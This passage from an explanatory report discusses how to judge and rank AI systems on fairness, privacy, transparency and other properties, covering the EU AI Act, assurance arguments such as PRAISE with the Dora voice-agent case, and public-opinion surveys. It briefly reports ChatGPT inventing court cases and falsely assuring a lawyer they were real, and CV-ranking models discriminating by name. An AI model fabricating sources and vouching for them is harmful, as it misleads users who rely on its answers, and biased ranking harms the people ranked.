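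A further difficulty arises when a regulator wants one ranking on behalf of everybody. The bank, the applicants and the supervisors may each have their own, and combining them is Arrow's original problem, with people as the voters. Even with a common set of grades, the result can depend on the order of the steps. Boyer-Kassem shows this with three scientists who grade two theories on three criteria. Here are his grades, with credit models and the people concerned with them in place of theories and scientists:

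| Model and property | Bank | Applicants | Supervisor | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fairness | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| A, privacy | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| A, transparency | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| A, median | Good | Good | Fair | |
| B, fairness | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| B, privacy | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| B, transparency | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| B, median | Good | Fair | Fair | |

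If each party first forms an overall view, two of the three rate A Good and two of the three rate B only Fair, so A wins. If the parties first agree on a grade for each property, A is Fair on two properties and B is Good on two, so B wins. A regulator who consults the public therefore has to choose whether to ask people for a verdict on each model or on each property, and that choice can change the winner even when the underlying grades are the same.

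### Parts that cannot replace one another

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues more directly against adding up the parts of trustworthiness. It sets three conditions for a person to have good grounds to rely on what a generative AI system tells them. The system must make the limits of its competence clear, users must be able to inspect and challenge its answers, and the system must not discount what people know because of who they are. The paper calls these conditions "non-fungible", meaning that doing better on one cannot make up for falling below the required level on another.

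On this argument, each condition prevents a different failure. In a 2023 American court case, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had assured him that they were. Links to a legal database would have made checking easier, but a system that sounds certain gives its users little reason to check. In another example, three language models that ranked CVs favoured names associated with white men over names associated with black men in all 27 comparisons of models and occupations. Telling recruiters about the bias would help them distrust the ranking, but would not correct it.

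These examples show that strength in one respect does not repair a weakness in another, but they do not show that strength can never outweigh weakness. A family can sensibly buy a house for its large garden, even though the garden does nothing to enlarge a small kitchen. The argument needs the further premise that each condition has a minimum that nothing else can outweigh. The paper builds this premise into its definition with the phrase "contextually required threshold", since nothing can make up for missing a level that is really required.

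The minimum for one condition may depend on how well the system meets the others. Suppose an AI legal assistant shows the relevant passage of the judgment beside every claim. A lawyer can then check each claim in seconds, so the assistant may need to say less about its own uncertainty. Here, better access to sources partly replaces warnings by lowering the minimum level of warning required. Some minimum probably remains, since people tend not to check an assistant that seems certain. The argument that other strengths can't make up for failing a condition is therefore convincing for severe failures, but not for every shortfall.

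It also doesn't rule out rankings, because it only separates systems that meet all the conditions from those that don't and leaves open how to order the ones that pass. According to the paper, composite scores may still be useful for summarising broad performance.

### What kinds of ranking remain

A bank can reach firm conclusions without knowing the exact weights. Suppose it is choosing a model for credit card applications, judges the models only on privacy and transparency, and has comparable scores for both. Its managers agree that privacy should have between 45 and 60 per cent of the weight but cannot agree on an exact figure.

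| Model | Privacy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| F | 80 | 50 |
| G | 60 | 65 |
| H | 62 | 70 |

H is better than G on both properties, so it ranks above G whatever the weights are. This holds even if privacy and transparency scores are not comparable, because each property is compared only with itself. F ranks above G whenever privacy has more than about 43 per cent of the weight, so all the managers can accept that ranking too. But the order of F and H reverses at about 53 per cent, which is inside the disputed range. The managers can therefore agree to reject G, but not on how to rank F and H.

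The result is a partial ranking for a stated purpose. If the bank wanted the model for a public register, where everyone may see the data, privacy might deserve only 20 per cent of the weight, and G would rank above F. Even ranking H above G depends on the list of properties being complete. If H turned out to discriminate and G did not, the bank would have to reconsider that ranking.

A partial ranking like this is less convenient than a complete one, but it shows where a decision needs a reason beyond the scores. If the managers choose F over H, they have to explain to applicants why, for this card, keeping their records private matters more than telling them more about why they were refused.

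## Minimum standards and reasoned arguments instead of a score

A bank can justify its choice of a credit model without combining privacy, fairness and other properties into a single score. It can set a minimum for every property, publish a separate result for each one, or argue that the people affected have no good reason to object. With any of these methods, someone still has to decide how much of each property is enough.

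### A minimum for every property

Let s₁, …, sₙ be a system's scores and t₁, …, tₙ the thresholds. The system passes if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every property i. This takes less information than finding the lowest score, as the minimum formula requires, because each score is compared only with its own threshold, so privacy and fairness, for example, need no common scale. A regulator can demand a false positive rate below 10 per cent and documentation that an outside auditor can follow, without saying how much one is worth relative to the other.

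The method also avoids Arrow's theorem because it only sorts models into pass and fail. If model A is better than model B on every property and both pass, the method treats them alike, which violates Arrow's unanimity condition. That is acceptable for a regulator deciding which models banks may use, but a bank that needs one model needs another way to choose among those that pass. It can discard any model that is worse than another on every property, then take the cheapest of the rest or use a composite score.

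A model that narrowly misses one threshold fails, however well it does on the other properties. If the threshold is 70 on each of nine properties, a model with 70 on all of them passes, while one with 95 on eight and 69 on the ninth fails. Test errors can also fail a model that meets every threshold. Suppose a model is truly 2 points above each threshold, and each test has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model has an 84 per cent chance of passing any one test but only a 21 per cent chance of passing all nine. Testing about four times as much would halve the error and raise the chance of passing all nine to 81 per cent. Thresholds therefore make most sense where something goes badly wrong below a certain level, and where the tests are precise near that level.

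Sometimes no system can meet the minimum standards. When base rates differ, a regulator who demanded exactly equal error rates and PPVs would reject every useful credit model that ever refuses a reliable applicant. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines advise against going ahead with a system in its existing form when a trade-off has no ethically acceptable answer. But applicants still need decisions, and rejecting the model makes matters worse if the bank's staff discriminate more than the model would have. The regulator could lower the standards, but it is often better to narrow the task, for instance by letting the model approve applications while an employee decides on every likely refusal.

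### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, sets minimum requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, including credit assessment. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must meet all of them and can't make up for failing one by doing well on another. The main requirements appear in Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The right-hand column applies them to the credit model.

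| Article | Requirement | Example for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Finding out whom wrong estimates could harm, and reducing the harm |
| 10 | Data governance | Checking past customers' records for errors and bias |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Logging how the model scored each application |
| 13 | Transparency | Telling the bank what the model can and cannot do |
| 14 | Human oversight | Letting an employee override a score |
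| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Testing the estimates on new applicants and against attacks |

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for credit models on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, recruitment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, a table from the business federation FEDIL gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason given in the amendment is that the technical standards were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

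Standards matter because the Act sets few numerical thresholds. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that fill in the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets a listed standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

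Only part of this work is complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act in July 2026, and it took effect as an officially listed standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, but not how accurate or robust a system has to be. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is planned for publication in January 2027.

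CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to save time. If the consultation on a draft standard has a positive result, they skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. A provider could then rely on a standard with known but uncorrected faults, unless the Commission's review catches them. So in practice, legislators name the properties, while committees, the Commission and providers set most of the required levels.

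Minimum requirements can also conflict with one another. The Act requires providers to look for bias, which may require data on ethnicity or health that European data protection law restricts. The Act therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a bank that bought its credit model can now also use such data to test it for bias. The legislators weighed privacy against fairness themselves and wrote the exception into law.

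### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission treated acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act with public services in mind. The proposal banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". It relied on an assessment before sale to ensure that these systems were highly trustworthy. For many systems, the developer could choose to do this assessment itself or use an outside auditor.

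Laux and his co-authors object that calling a risk acceptable is a value judgement. Engineers know more than applicants do about how often a model errs, but this does not entitle them to decide for everyone how many errors are tolerable. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people about whom a system decides. Laux and his co-authors also argue that trustworthiness depends on continuing controls, communication and accountability, so a label given before sale cannot establish it permanently.

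The objection about value judgements is convincing. Suppose a developer finds that its credit model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of reliable applicants, and calls this acceptable. That may give the bank good reason to rely on the model, but it gives applicants much less reason to, because they do not know whether anyone asked the people affected by the errors, or whether the bank will correct a mistake. The adopted Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it still does not give them a say in what counts as an acceptable risk.

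The objection about time is weaker, because providers have to monitor high-risk systems after sale and have them assessed again after a substantial modification. Few buyers can inspect a model, so they also need some kind of sign. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE mark, which high-risk systems have to carry, as a heuristic whose reliability depends on human oversight. The mark is a reasonable substitute for inspection if the checks behind it are good.

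Another critique, *Beyond trustworthy AI*, points out that the adopted Act sets no explicit goal concerning human trust. This seems more a strength than a fault, because audits and sanctions can enforce trustworthiness but not trust, as Laux and his co-authors themselves note.

### Profiles without a total

A pass also doesn't show by how much a system passed. A profile does, because it reports a level for each property instead of a total. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, propose such a profile, called a health check, for organisations that use generative AI in software engineering. They based it on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, cars and banking. Its eight scales cover data, checks on the AI's work, containment (how well the rest of the system is protected from the AI), traceability, governance,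 human oversight, the authority that the organisation gives to AI, and whether staff keep the skills to judge what the AI produces.

Each scale has five levels, and a higher level is not necessarily better. Bosch and colleagues refuse to combine them because one number would hide the differences that matter. They had used a single five-level ladder in earlier work and gave it up after the interviews. These are their ratings on five of the scales for a developer of driver-assistance software and a supplier of software that plans airline crews' schedules:

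| | Driver assistance | Crew planning |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the AI | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Checks on the AI's work | 3 (aiming for 5) | 3 |
| Data | 4 | 3 |
| Containment | 3 | 2 |
| Traceability | 3 | 3 |

Level 3 for checks means something different in each profile, although the profiles look alike. The driver-assistance developer aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, and its architect told the interviewers that the methods to demonstrate this do not yet exist. The crew planners can see how their schedules turn out and correct them. Neither a total nor the table shows this difference, so a reader also has to know what the software is for.

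Bosch and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's authority with the checks, data, containment and human oversight that should support it. An organisation is taking serious risks if the authority exceeds the support, and unnecessary precautions if the support exceeds the authority. In one national government body, 94 per cent of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the rules, which suggests too much authority. A retail bank required a person to approve everything its AI did, although the AI only made suggestions. Its representative admitted that this slowed the bank down but defended it as a way to reduce risk.

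This is a sensible way to read a profile, but it brings back the comparison between scales that the profile was supposed to avoid. Bosch and colleagues state that the meaning of a level is specific to its scale, so level 4 for authority does not obviously exceed level 3 for checks. They also allow compensation, since strong containment can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. They accept that a start-up may rationally combine level 4 for authority with level 1 for checks, although their own rule clearly counts this as too much authority and the start-up's customers might not find it acceptable. The rule is a hypothesis that they have not yet tested against incidents or productivity.

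The health check leaves out fairness because the people interviewed, such as architects and technical leads, did not raise it as a main concern. People denied loans by the software might well have raised it. A profile shows only the properties its authors included, and readers still have to choose among profiles. A profile is therefore useful evidence for a bank, but the bank still has to give a reason for its decision.

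### From evidence to a claim about acceptability

Engineers already have a format for giving such reasons, the assurance argument, which they mostly use to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the format from safety to ethics. Their template, called PRAISE, leads to the claim that a given use of a system is ethically acceptable, which they define to mean that "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". They illustrate it with an imaginary service of driverless taxis from a city's main station:

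1. Describe the system, its purpose, and the place and people around it.
2. List the benefits to each group, with evidence of how likely and how important they are. A hoped-for benefit cannot justify a real risk.
3. List the harms to each group that remain after precautions, with their likelihood and severity. These include loss of privacy, discrimination and lost work as well as injury.
4. List the limits on people's autonomy. Does the system manipulate or deceive them? Does it act on reasons they would endorse? Can they refuse it, and can they stop it? A woman alone in a taxi at night might not want it to pick up a group of drunken men.
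5. Put the three lists side by side and look for unfair combinations. No group may bear only risk, no group at risk may go uncompensated if it gains very little, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. Taxi drivers who lose their work, for example, need compensation or retraining.
6. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, as it would if disabled passengers could not use the taxis.
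7. Bring together experts and the groups affected, or people they trust to represent them. They compare their judgements about the case with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it.

Steps 5 to 7 support a claim that the distribution of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy is fair. Porter and colleagues argue that if it is fair, nobody affected could reasonably reject the system's use. If unfair combinations of these cannot be removed, the system should not be deployed as planned.

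Most of the properties on the official lists have a place in this structure. Safety, security and privacy come under harm, human oversight under autonomy, and fairness under both harm and distribution. Transparency supports every step, because the people checking the argument need truthful, relevant and clear information, in the right amount, about the machine and its makers' decisions. Accountability is missing because Porter and colleagues leave responsibility to a separate argument, which they have yet to write.

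### What nobody could reasonably reject

The test of reasonable rejection comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, which holds that right conduct follows principles that no one could reasonably reject, assuming that everyone is looking for principles that others could accept too. Whether a principle passes depends on the reasons people have for rejecting it, not on how many people actually accept it. For example, an applicant can reasonably reject a credit model that refuses her because of where her parents were born. The refusal alone is not a reasonable ground for rejecting the model, since any workable way of lending refuses somebody.

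Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Suppose a new credit model saves 100,000 applicants ten minutes each, almost two years in all, but wrongly refuses 20 people, who then cannot pay for urgent repairs to their homes. A composite score might favour the model, because it lets many small gains outweigh a severe loss. On Scanlon's approach, the bank has to compare saving one person ten minutes with leaving another unable to repair their home, and the repair clearly matters more.

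PRAISE only partly follows Scanlon, because it mostly lists benefits and harms by group. If "applicants" count as one group, that group includes both the 100,000 and the 20, and it gains overall. The check for entrenched inequality helps if the 20 share a trait, such as a disability or a dialect, but not if they are simply unlucky.

Porter and colleagues also considered John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing who they will be in it. They thought it more realistic to ask people to aim for an outcome they could justify to everyone else. They acknowledged that both approaches are idealised, since people are not always motivated by moral reasons.

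### Dora, a healthcare voice agent

The published test of PRAISE concerns Dora, a system that telephones patients after routine treatment, asks about their symptoms and decides who needs to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts (regional organisations) in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned it when Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, reported their interim findings. They worked through the template in four workshops. This is a selection of what they found:

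| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Convenient, consistent care | Missed complications, bias | May change how they speak; consent is mostly implied |
| Clinicians | More time for difficult work | Burnout, loss of practice for trainees, unclear liability | Little say in whether Dora is used |
| Healthcare providers | Lower costs, more capacity | Problems linking IT systems, legal risk | Not assessed |
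| Developer | Profit, reputation | Financial and legal risk | Not assessed |

The evidence was strongest for patients and providers. After cataract operations, Dora flagged 94 per cent of the patients an eye specialist would have flagged (95 per cent interval 85 to 98) and cleared 86 per cent of those the specialist would have cleared. In another review, 742 of 1,015 patients completed the call, and 60 per cent of those needed no further appointment. The other 273 did not answer or finish the call, and the case study has no information on whether they had anything in common. On one pathway, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks. The new target was three or four weeks, which could help even patients who cannot use Dora.

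A threshold would have been a cruder way to judge this evidence. If the health service required a system to catch 90 per cent of the patients who need attention, Dora would pass if judged on its estimate of 94 per cent, but fail if the whole interval had to be above 90. Neither result would reflect the effects on clinicians, who turned out to be the main concern of the workshops. If Dora handles the easy calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases. They might also take the blame for Dora's mistakes, although their employers chose the system. Kaas and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The benefits to clinicians were less certain because they depend on how hospitals use the time saved.

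The workshops also revealed a trade-off. Dora can call 80 patients at the same time, but clinicians cannot step in during those calls. Letting them do so would remove much of the reason for using Dora.

Kaas and colleagues found no clearly unfair combination of benefits and risks, provided that the limits on autonomy were not "undue". But they found that Dora might entrench disadvantages for clinicians and for patients who speak little English, have complex needs or are uncomfortable on the telephone. They proposed offering patients a human caller or a number to call, clarifying who is responsible for mistakes, and giving clinicians more support and training. They did not conclude that Dora was acceptable or report that anyone had made these changes.

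This test of the method is encouraging but limited. The template drew attention to clinicians' autonomy, which an assessment of the software alone could easily have missed, and it led to practical proposals. But the question of who is accountable for Dora's mistakes came up repeatedly, and PRAISE does not address it, though accountability should probably be part of the argument.

### Who judges, and what counts as tolerable

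Three of the six people who wrote the Dora study worked for Dora's developer, and the six were the only participants in its workshops. They planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. So the finding that most patients would have no reason to object came from people who were not there as patients, some of whom had an interest in the answer. Laux and his co-authors' complaint about the AI Act applies here too. A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues described a related problem in software. If the same AI writes a program and its tests, "you test what you implemented and not what you should".

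PRAISE has some protection against this because it gives the evidence for each claim. A clinician who reads that Dora reduces burnout can ask for the data, whereas she could do little with a score of 82. Porter and colleagues also want the most vulnerable groups to take part, along with an independent person such as an ethicist. It would be better still if someone other than the developer had the job of arguing the opposite case, with the money and access to do it properly.

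Even a well-chosen group may not settle what is reasonable. In the final step, the participants stop when none of them has to make an unpalatable compromise, so each has a veto. A company that dislikes paying compensation could veto a fair plan, and tired or badly informed representatives could agree to an unfair one. Agreement is therefore evidence, but not proof, that nobody could reasonably object.

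Sincere people can also disagree about whether to judge before or after the outcome is known. Before the calls, each cataract patient can expect a quicker follow-up in return for a small risk that Dora misses a complication, which seems worthwhile. Afterwards, a patient whose complication Dora missed has a serious complaint. Contractualists disagree about which of these standpoints counts. PRAISE records the likelihood of each harm, which fits the earlier one better.

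The argument also depends on who counts as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether the argument should cover the people who mine the metals for a system's hardware, or future generations. They leave the question open, but warn that a narrow scope could become "wilful myopia". The Dora study left out environmental damage to keep the task manageable.

The most serious objection is that deciding what counts as "tolerable", "undue" or "equitable" still requires the same weighing. Porter and colleagues have no settled way to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy, or to decide how much of either is too much. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that health benefits, professional skills and autonomy have no common scale, and leave the problem to future work. They suggest that Dora might not unduly limit clinicians' autonomy, because clinicians in a public health service already have little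 say over the procedures they follow. But if existing practice sets the standard, people who already have little control have weaker grounds to object when a new system takes away more of it.

No method can avoid this weighing, because a bank that protects applicants' records by giving worse explanations has given up something of value. PRAISE adds an obligation to say who loses and why they should accept the loss. One of the losers is the refused applicant who cannot find out what to change before she applies again. The bank might offer her a meeting with an employee who can see the details of her case, which a score would not have prompted it to do. Making these arguments takes considerable work, though, and is probably worthwhile only for systems that can seriously harm someone.

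## What affected people weigh when they judge a system

Surveys can reach far more people than the six who took part in the workshops on Dora, and researchers have used them to estimate how much each property matters to the public. Asking people directly how important each property is reveals little, because they can say that fairness, privacy and accuracy all matter without having to choose between them. Most of the studies below therefore ask people to judge systems that lack at least one desirable property.

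### How a conjoint experiment finds the weights

In a conjoint experiment, people judge systems that differ in several features at once. Suppose a survey shows respondents two credit models at a time and asks which one the bank should use. For each model, a computer randomly chooses whether it is 80 or 90 per cent accurate and whether refused applicants can appeal. The table shows how often respondents choose each kind of model when it appears.

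| | Appeal | No appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 65% | 55% |
| 80% accurate | 45% | 35% |

Models with an appeal win (65 + 45)/2 = 55 per cent of the time and models without one (55 + 35)/2 = 45 per cent, so the effect of an appeal is 10 percentage points. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the random draw makes both kinds of model equally accurate on average. The same sum for accuracy gives 60 − 40 = 20 points. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect:

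effect of an appeal = P(chosen | appeal) − P(chosen | no appeal)

Ten points of accuracy count twice as much to respondents as the option to appeal. If every point of accuracy counts equally, five points make up for losing that option. A composite score needs this kind of exchange rate, and respondents did not have to name any weights to provide it.

The result depends on the range of accuracy the researchers chose. If they had compared 80 per cent accuracy with 81, the effect of accuracy would have been about 2 points, and the appeal would have looked five times as important as accuracy. The respondents also had to pick one of the two models, even if they wanted the bank to use neither, so their choices show which model they preferred but not whether they found it acceptable.

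### An average that describes nobody

In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked 1,099 German adults from an online panel each to rate, from 1 to 7, eight versions of software that looks for tax fraud. Each version was shown with a green tick or a red cross beside each of seven properties, which were explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and working without human supervision. Official lists include human supervision instead, but the researchers thought that people might prefer a machine to a biased or corrupt official.

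On average, accountability, defined as the tax office being liable for any damage from false accusations, raised the rating most, by 0.80 points. Fairness, security and privacy each added 0.66 points, accuracy 0.64, explainability 0.57, and the absence of supervision 0.32. All the properties except the absence of supervision raised the rating about equally.

Kieslich and colleagues then sorted the respondents into five groups whose members had similar priorities. The effects below follow from the average ratings they report for each group.

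| Group | Share | Fairness | Privacy | Accountability | No supervision | Rating of version with all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 | 6.3 |
| Indifferent | 24% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 4.4 |
| Safety concerned | 15% | +0.3 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.1 | 6.1 |
| Fairness concerned | 15% | +1.7 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.1 | 6.1 |
| Human in the loop | 14% | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
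| Everyone | 100% | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 5.3 |

No group's preferences match the average in the bottom row. The average respondent mildly favours software without supervision, but one group strongly opposes it, another clearly wants it, and two hardly care. A tax office that followed the average would build the version with all seven properties and expect a rating of 5.3, but the people who want a human in the loop would like that version less than any of the incomplete ones.

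The groups are also a simplification. The analysis supported either five or eleven, and the researchers chose five because they were easier to interpret. They also left out 104 people who had given every version the same rating. Counting them as indifferent would raise that group's share from 24 to 31 per cent.

The ratings of the largest group, the ethically concerned, also cast doubt on whether weights can describe how people judge a system. This group gave the seven incomplete versions, which had exactly three properties each, about 2.1 on average. If every property added the same amount, a version with none would get about −1 on a scale that starts at 1. These people may instead apply a set of thresholds, rejecting any system with a serious gap. The study cannot show whether they do, because nobody saw a version with five or six properties.

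### Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) described systems using amounts rather than ticks and crosses, so it can show how much accuracy people would exchange for an appeal. In December 2019, its survey asked 2,143 UK residents to choose between pairs of systems for processing work visas and parking permits. Some respondents read that parking permits depended on location, which left officials little discretion. Others read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot. The table gives the change in a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

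| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy up from 80 to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy up from 80 to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost up from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human share of the decision up from 0 to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Personal data not shared | Not asked | +7 | +8 |

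Horvath and colleagues conclude that accuracy and cost influenced people more than human involvement, transparency or data sharing. This holds for the ranges they tested, but a rise in accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent removes 19 out of 20 errors, and few real improvements are so large. The ranking changes for a rise from 80 to 90 per cent, where losing the right to appeal reduced support for a system more than the extra accuracy increased it in all three cases. In the German survey, too, the property people valued most concerned what happens after a mistake.

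Transparency may have had a small effect because it meant only that details of the algorithm were available on request. Telling applicants why they were refused might matter more. The human share of the decision was also hard to picture, since even the fully automatic option had an administrator processing the application. Weak evidence suggests that respondents preferred a human share of just 25 per cent where officials had much discretion.

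Horvath and colleagues found little sign that human involvement made up for faults such as low accuracy, though they had expected it to. People who disliked an inaccurate system disliked it about as much when officials made most of the decision.

### What people will give up for equal impact

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked respondents to choose between an "equal treatment" algorithm, which ignores group membership but makes more errors about one group, and an "equal impact" algorithm, which removes that disparity but is less accurate overall.

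In the first experiment, a conjoint study in August 2023, 1,975 people each made twelve choices about lending, insurance and healthcare. They chose equal impact in 53.5 per cent of cases. The researchers worried that percentages such as "20% more likely to be misclassified" had meant little to participants, so they ran a second experiment with 594 people who had passed a comprehension test. These people read how many out of 100 qualified men and women a bank would wrongly refuse, and how such errors affect the bank and applicants.

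| Accuracy lost through equal impact | Chose equal impact, first experiment | Chose equal impact, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | Not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | Left out because of a misprint |

Support fell steeply in both experiments. The fall looks steeper in the second, but its figures are a statistical model's predictions for a typical respondent, which tend to lie further from 50 per cent than raw shares do. Support was also higher when the change would remove more unfairness. In the second experiment, it was 29 per cent when the original algorithm's rate of wrongful refusals was 4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 73 per cent when the gap was 20 points.

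It matters who bears the loss of accuracy. In the second experiment, the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 per cent of both qualified men and qualified women, whatever its overall accuracy. Any further loss of accuracy therefore came from loans to people who would not repay. Respondents who accepted equal impact at a loss of 2 points but rejected it at a loss of 15 points were reacting to more bad loans. They might have answered differently if the extra errors had been wrongful refusals.

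Political party divided people more than any other personal characteristic except their general views on justice. In the first experiment, Democrats had a 66 per cent chance of choosing equal impact, Independents 54 per cent and Republicans 33 per cent. In the second, the figures were 66, 41 and 34 per cent. But all three groups responded similarly to losses in accuracy. Even Democrats preferred equal treatment once equal impact reduced accuracy by 20 points, and Republicans were evenly split when it reduced accuracy by only 5.

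### Naming fairness and paying for it

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, compared what people say is important with what they choose. In 2022 they surveyed 9,030 Americans about either loans or jailing defendants before trial. Each respondent chose ten times between two decision-makers, each a human or an algorithm. For each decision-maker, respondents saw the rate of crime or loan default among the people it released or approved, and its false positive rates for white and for minority people. A false positive was a low-risk person whom the decision-maker jailed or denied a loan. The survey text explained that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about fairness and discrimination.

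The table shows how much one additional percentage point changed a decision-maker's chance of being chosen.

| One point more of | Jail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positives, minority | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| False positives, white | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

A one-point difference counted about four times as much in the loan survey as in the jail survey. The loan figures ran from 0 to 10 and the jail figures from 10 to 50, a range four times as wide. Respondents may therefore have judged each number mainly against the other numbers they saw, rather than by what it means to jail one more harmless person. If so, the order of the properties is more reliable than their exact weights.

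When asked directly for the most important goal, 26 per cent of people in the jail survey and 24 per cent in the loan survey named equal false positive rates, while 20 and 18 per cent named low false positive rates. In their choices, however, people gave more weight to low rates than to equal ones. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people support fairness more in principle than in practice, or that they gave the answer they thought others expected.

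Another explanation is that respondents had to calculate the gap themselves by subtraction. People with a degree and people who took longer gave the gap no more weight than others did, which counts against this explanation, but nobody knows whether showing the gap in the table would change the result.

The conclusion that fairness was the lowest priority is nevertheless too strong, because the gap cannot change unless at least one group's error rate changes. Suppose a decision-maker wrongly jails 20 per cent of low-risk white defendants and 40 per cent of low-risk minority defendants, and a reform makes both rates 30 per cent. By the study's estimates, the fall in the minority rate raises support by 10 × 0.8 = 8 points, the rise in the white rate lowers it by 10 × 0.6 = 6, and closing the gap raises it by 20 × 0.2 = 4. Support rises by 6 points overall, although the average of the two rates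 stays the same. Respondents cared little about the gap itself, but they did care that minority defendants suffered more of the errors.

This also brings the study closer to that of Mourali and colleagues, who found a political split too. Bansak and Paulson found that Democrats and Republicans ranked the measures similarly, but the additional weight on minority errors was especially large among Democrats and absent among Republicans. The split is probably sharper in Mourali and colleagues' study because its respondents chose between two named principles, "equal treatment" and "equal impact", which resemble the slogans of a familiar political dispute.

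People preferred human decision-makers even when algorithms had equally good figures, by 7.6 percentage points for jail decisions and 4.3 for loans. In the jail survey, an algorithm could overcome this preference by cutting the crime rate by 8 points, but not by only closing the gap in false positive rates. People gave each property about the same weight whether they were judging a human or a machine. The debate about biased algorithms had apparently not led them to demand more fairness from software than from judges.

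### Developers, the public and other countries

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who build AI systems have different priorities from the public. The survey's three American samples, excluding inattentive respondents, comprised 516 members of the public, 607 people who do small paid tasks online, and 140 AI practitioners. Each person picked the five most important of twelve values. In the public sample, 76 per cent picked safety, and more than 60 per cent picked each of privacy, performance and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

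Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession. Fifty-two per cent of them called themselves liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about a quarter of the difference between the two groups' views of fairness. Even so, a development team that relies on its own sense of what matters has reason to check it.

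The survey also asked what developers should do when two values conflict. Most people in every sample put privacy before performance, and safety before both autonomy and transparency. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance. Across the samples, people favoured performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising. Liberals were more likely than others to put fairness before performance but, surprisingly, people who had experienced discrimination were not. Sample, situation and personal background explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in these answers, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same sample with similar backgrounds who were judging the same situation.

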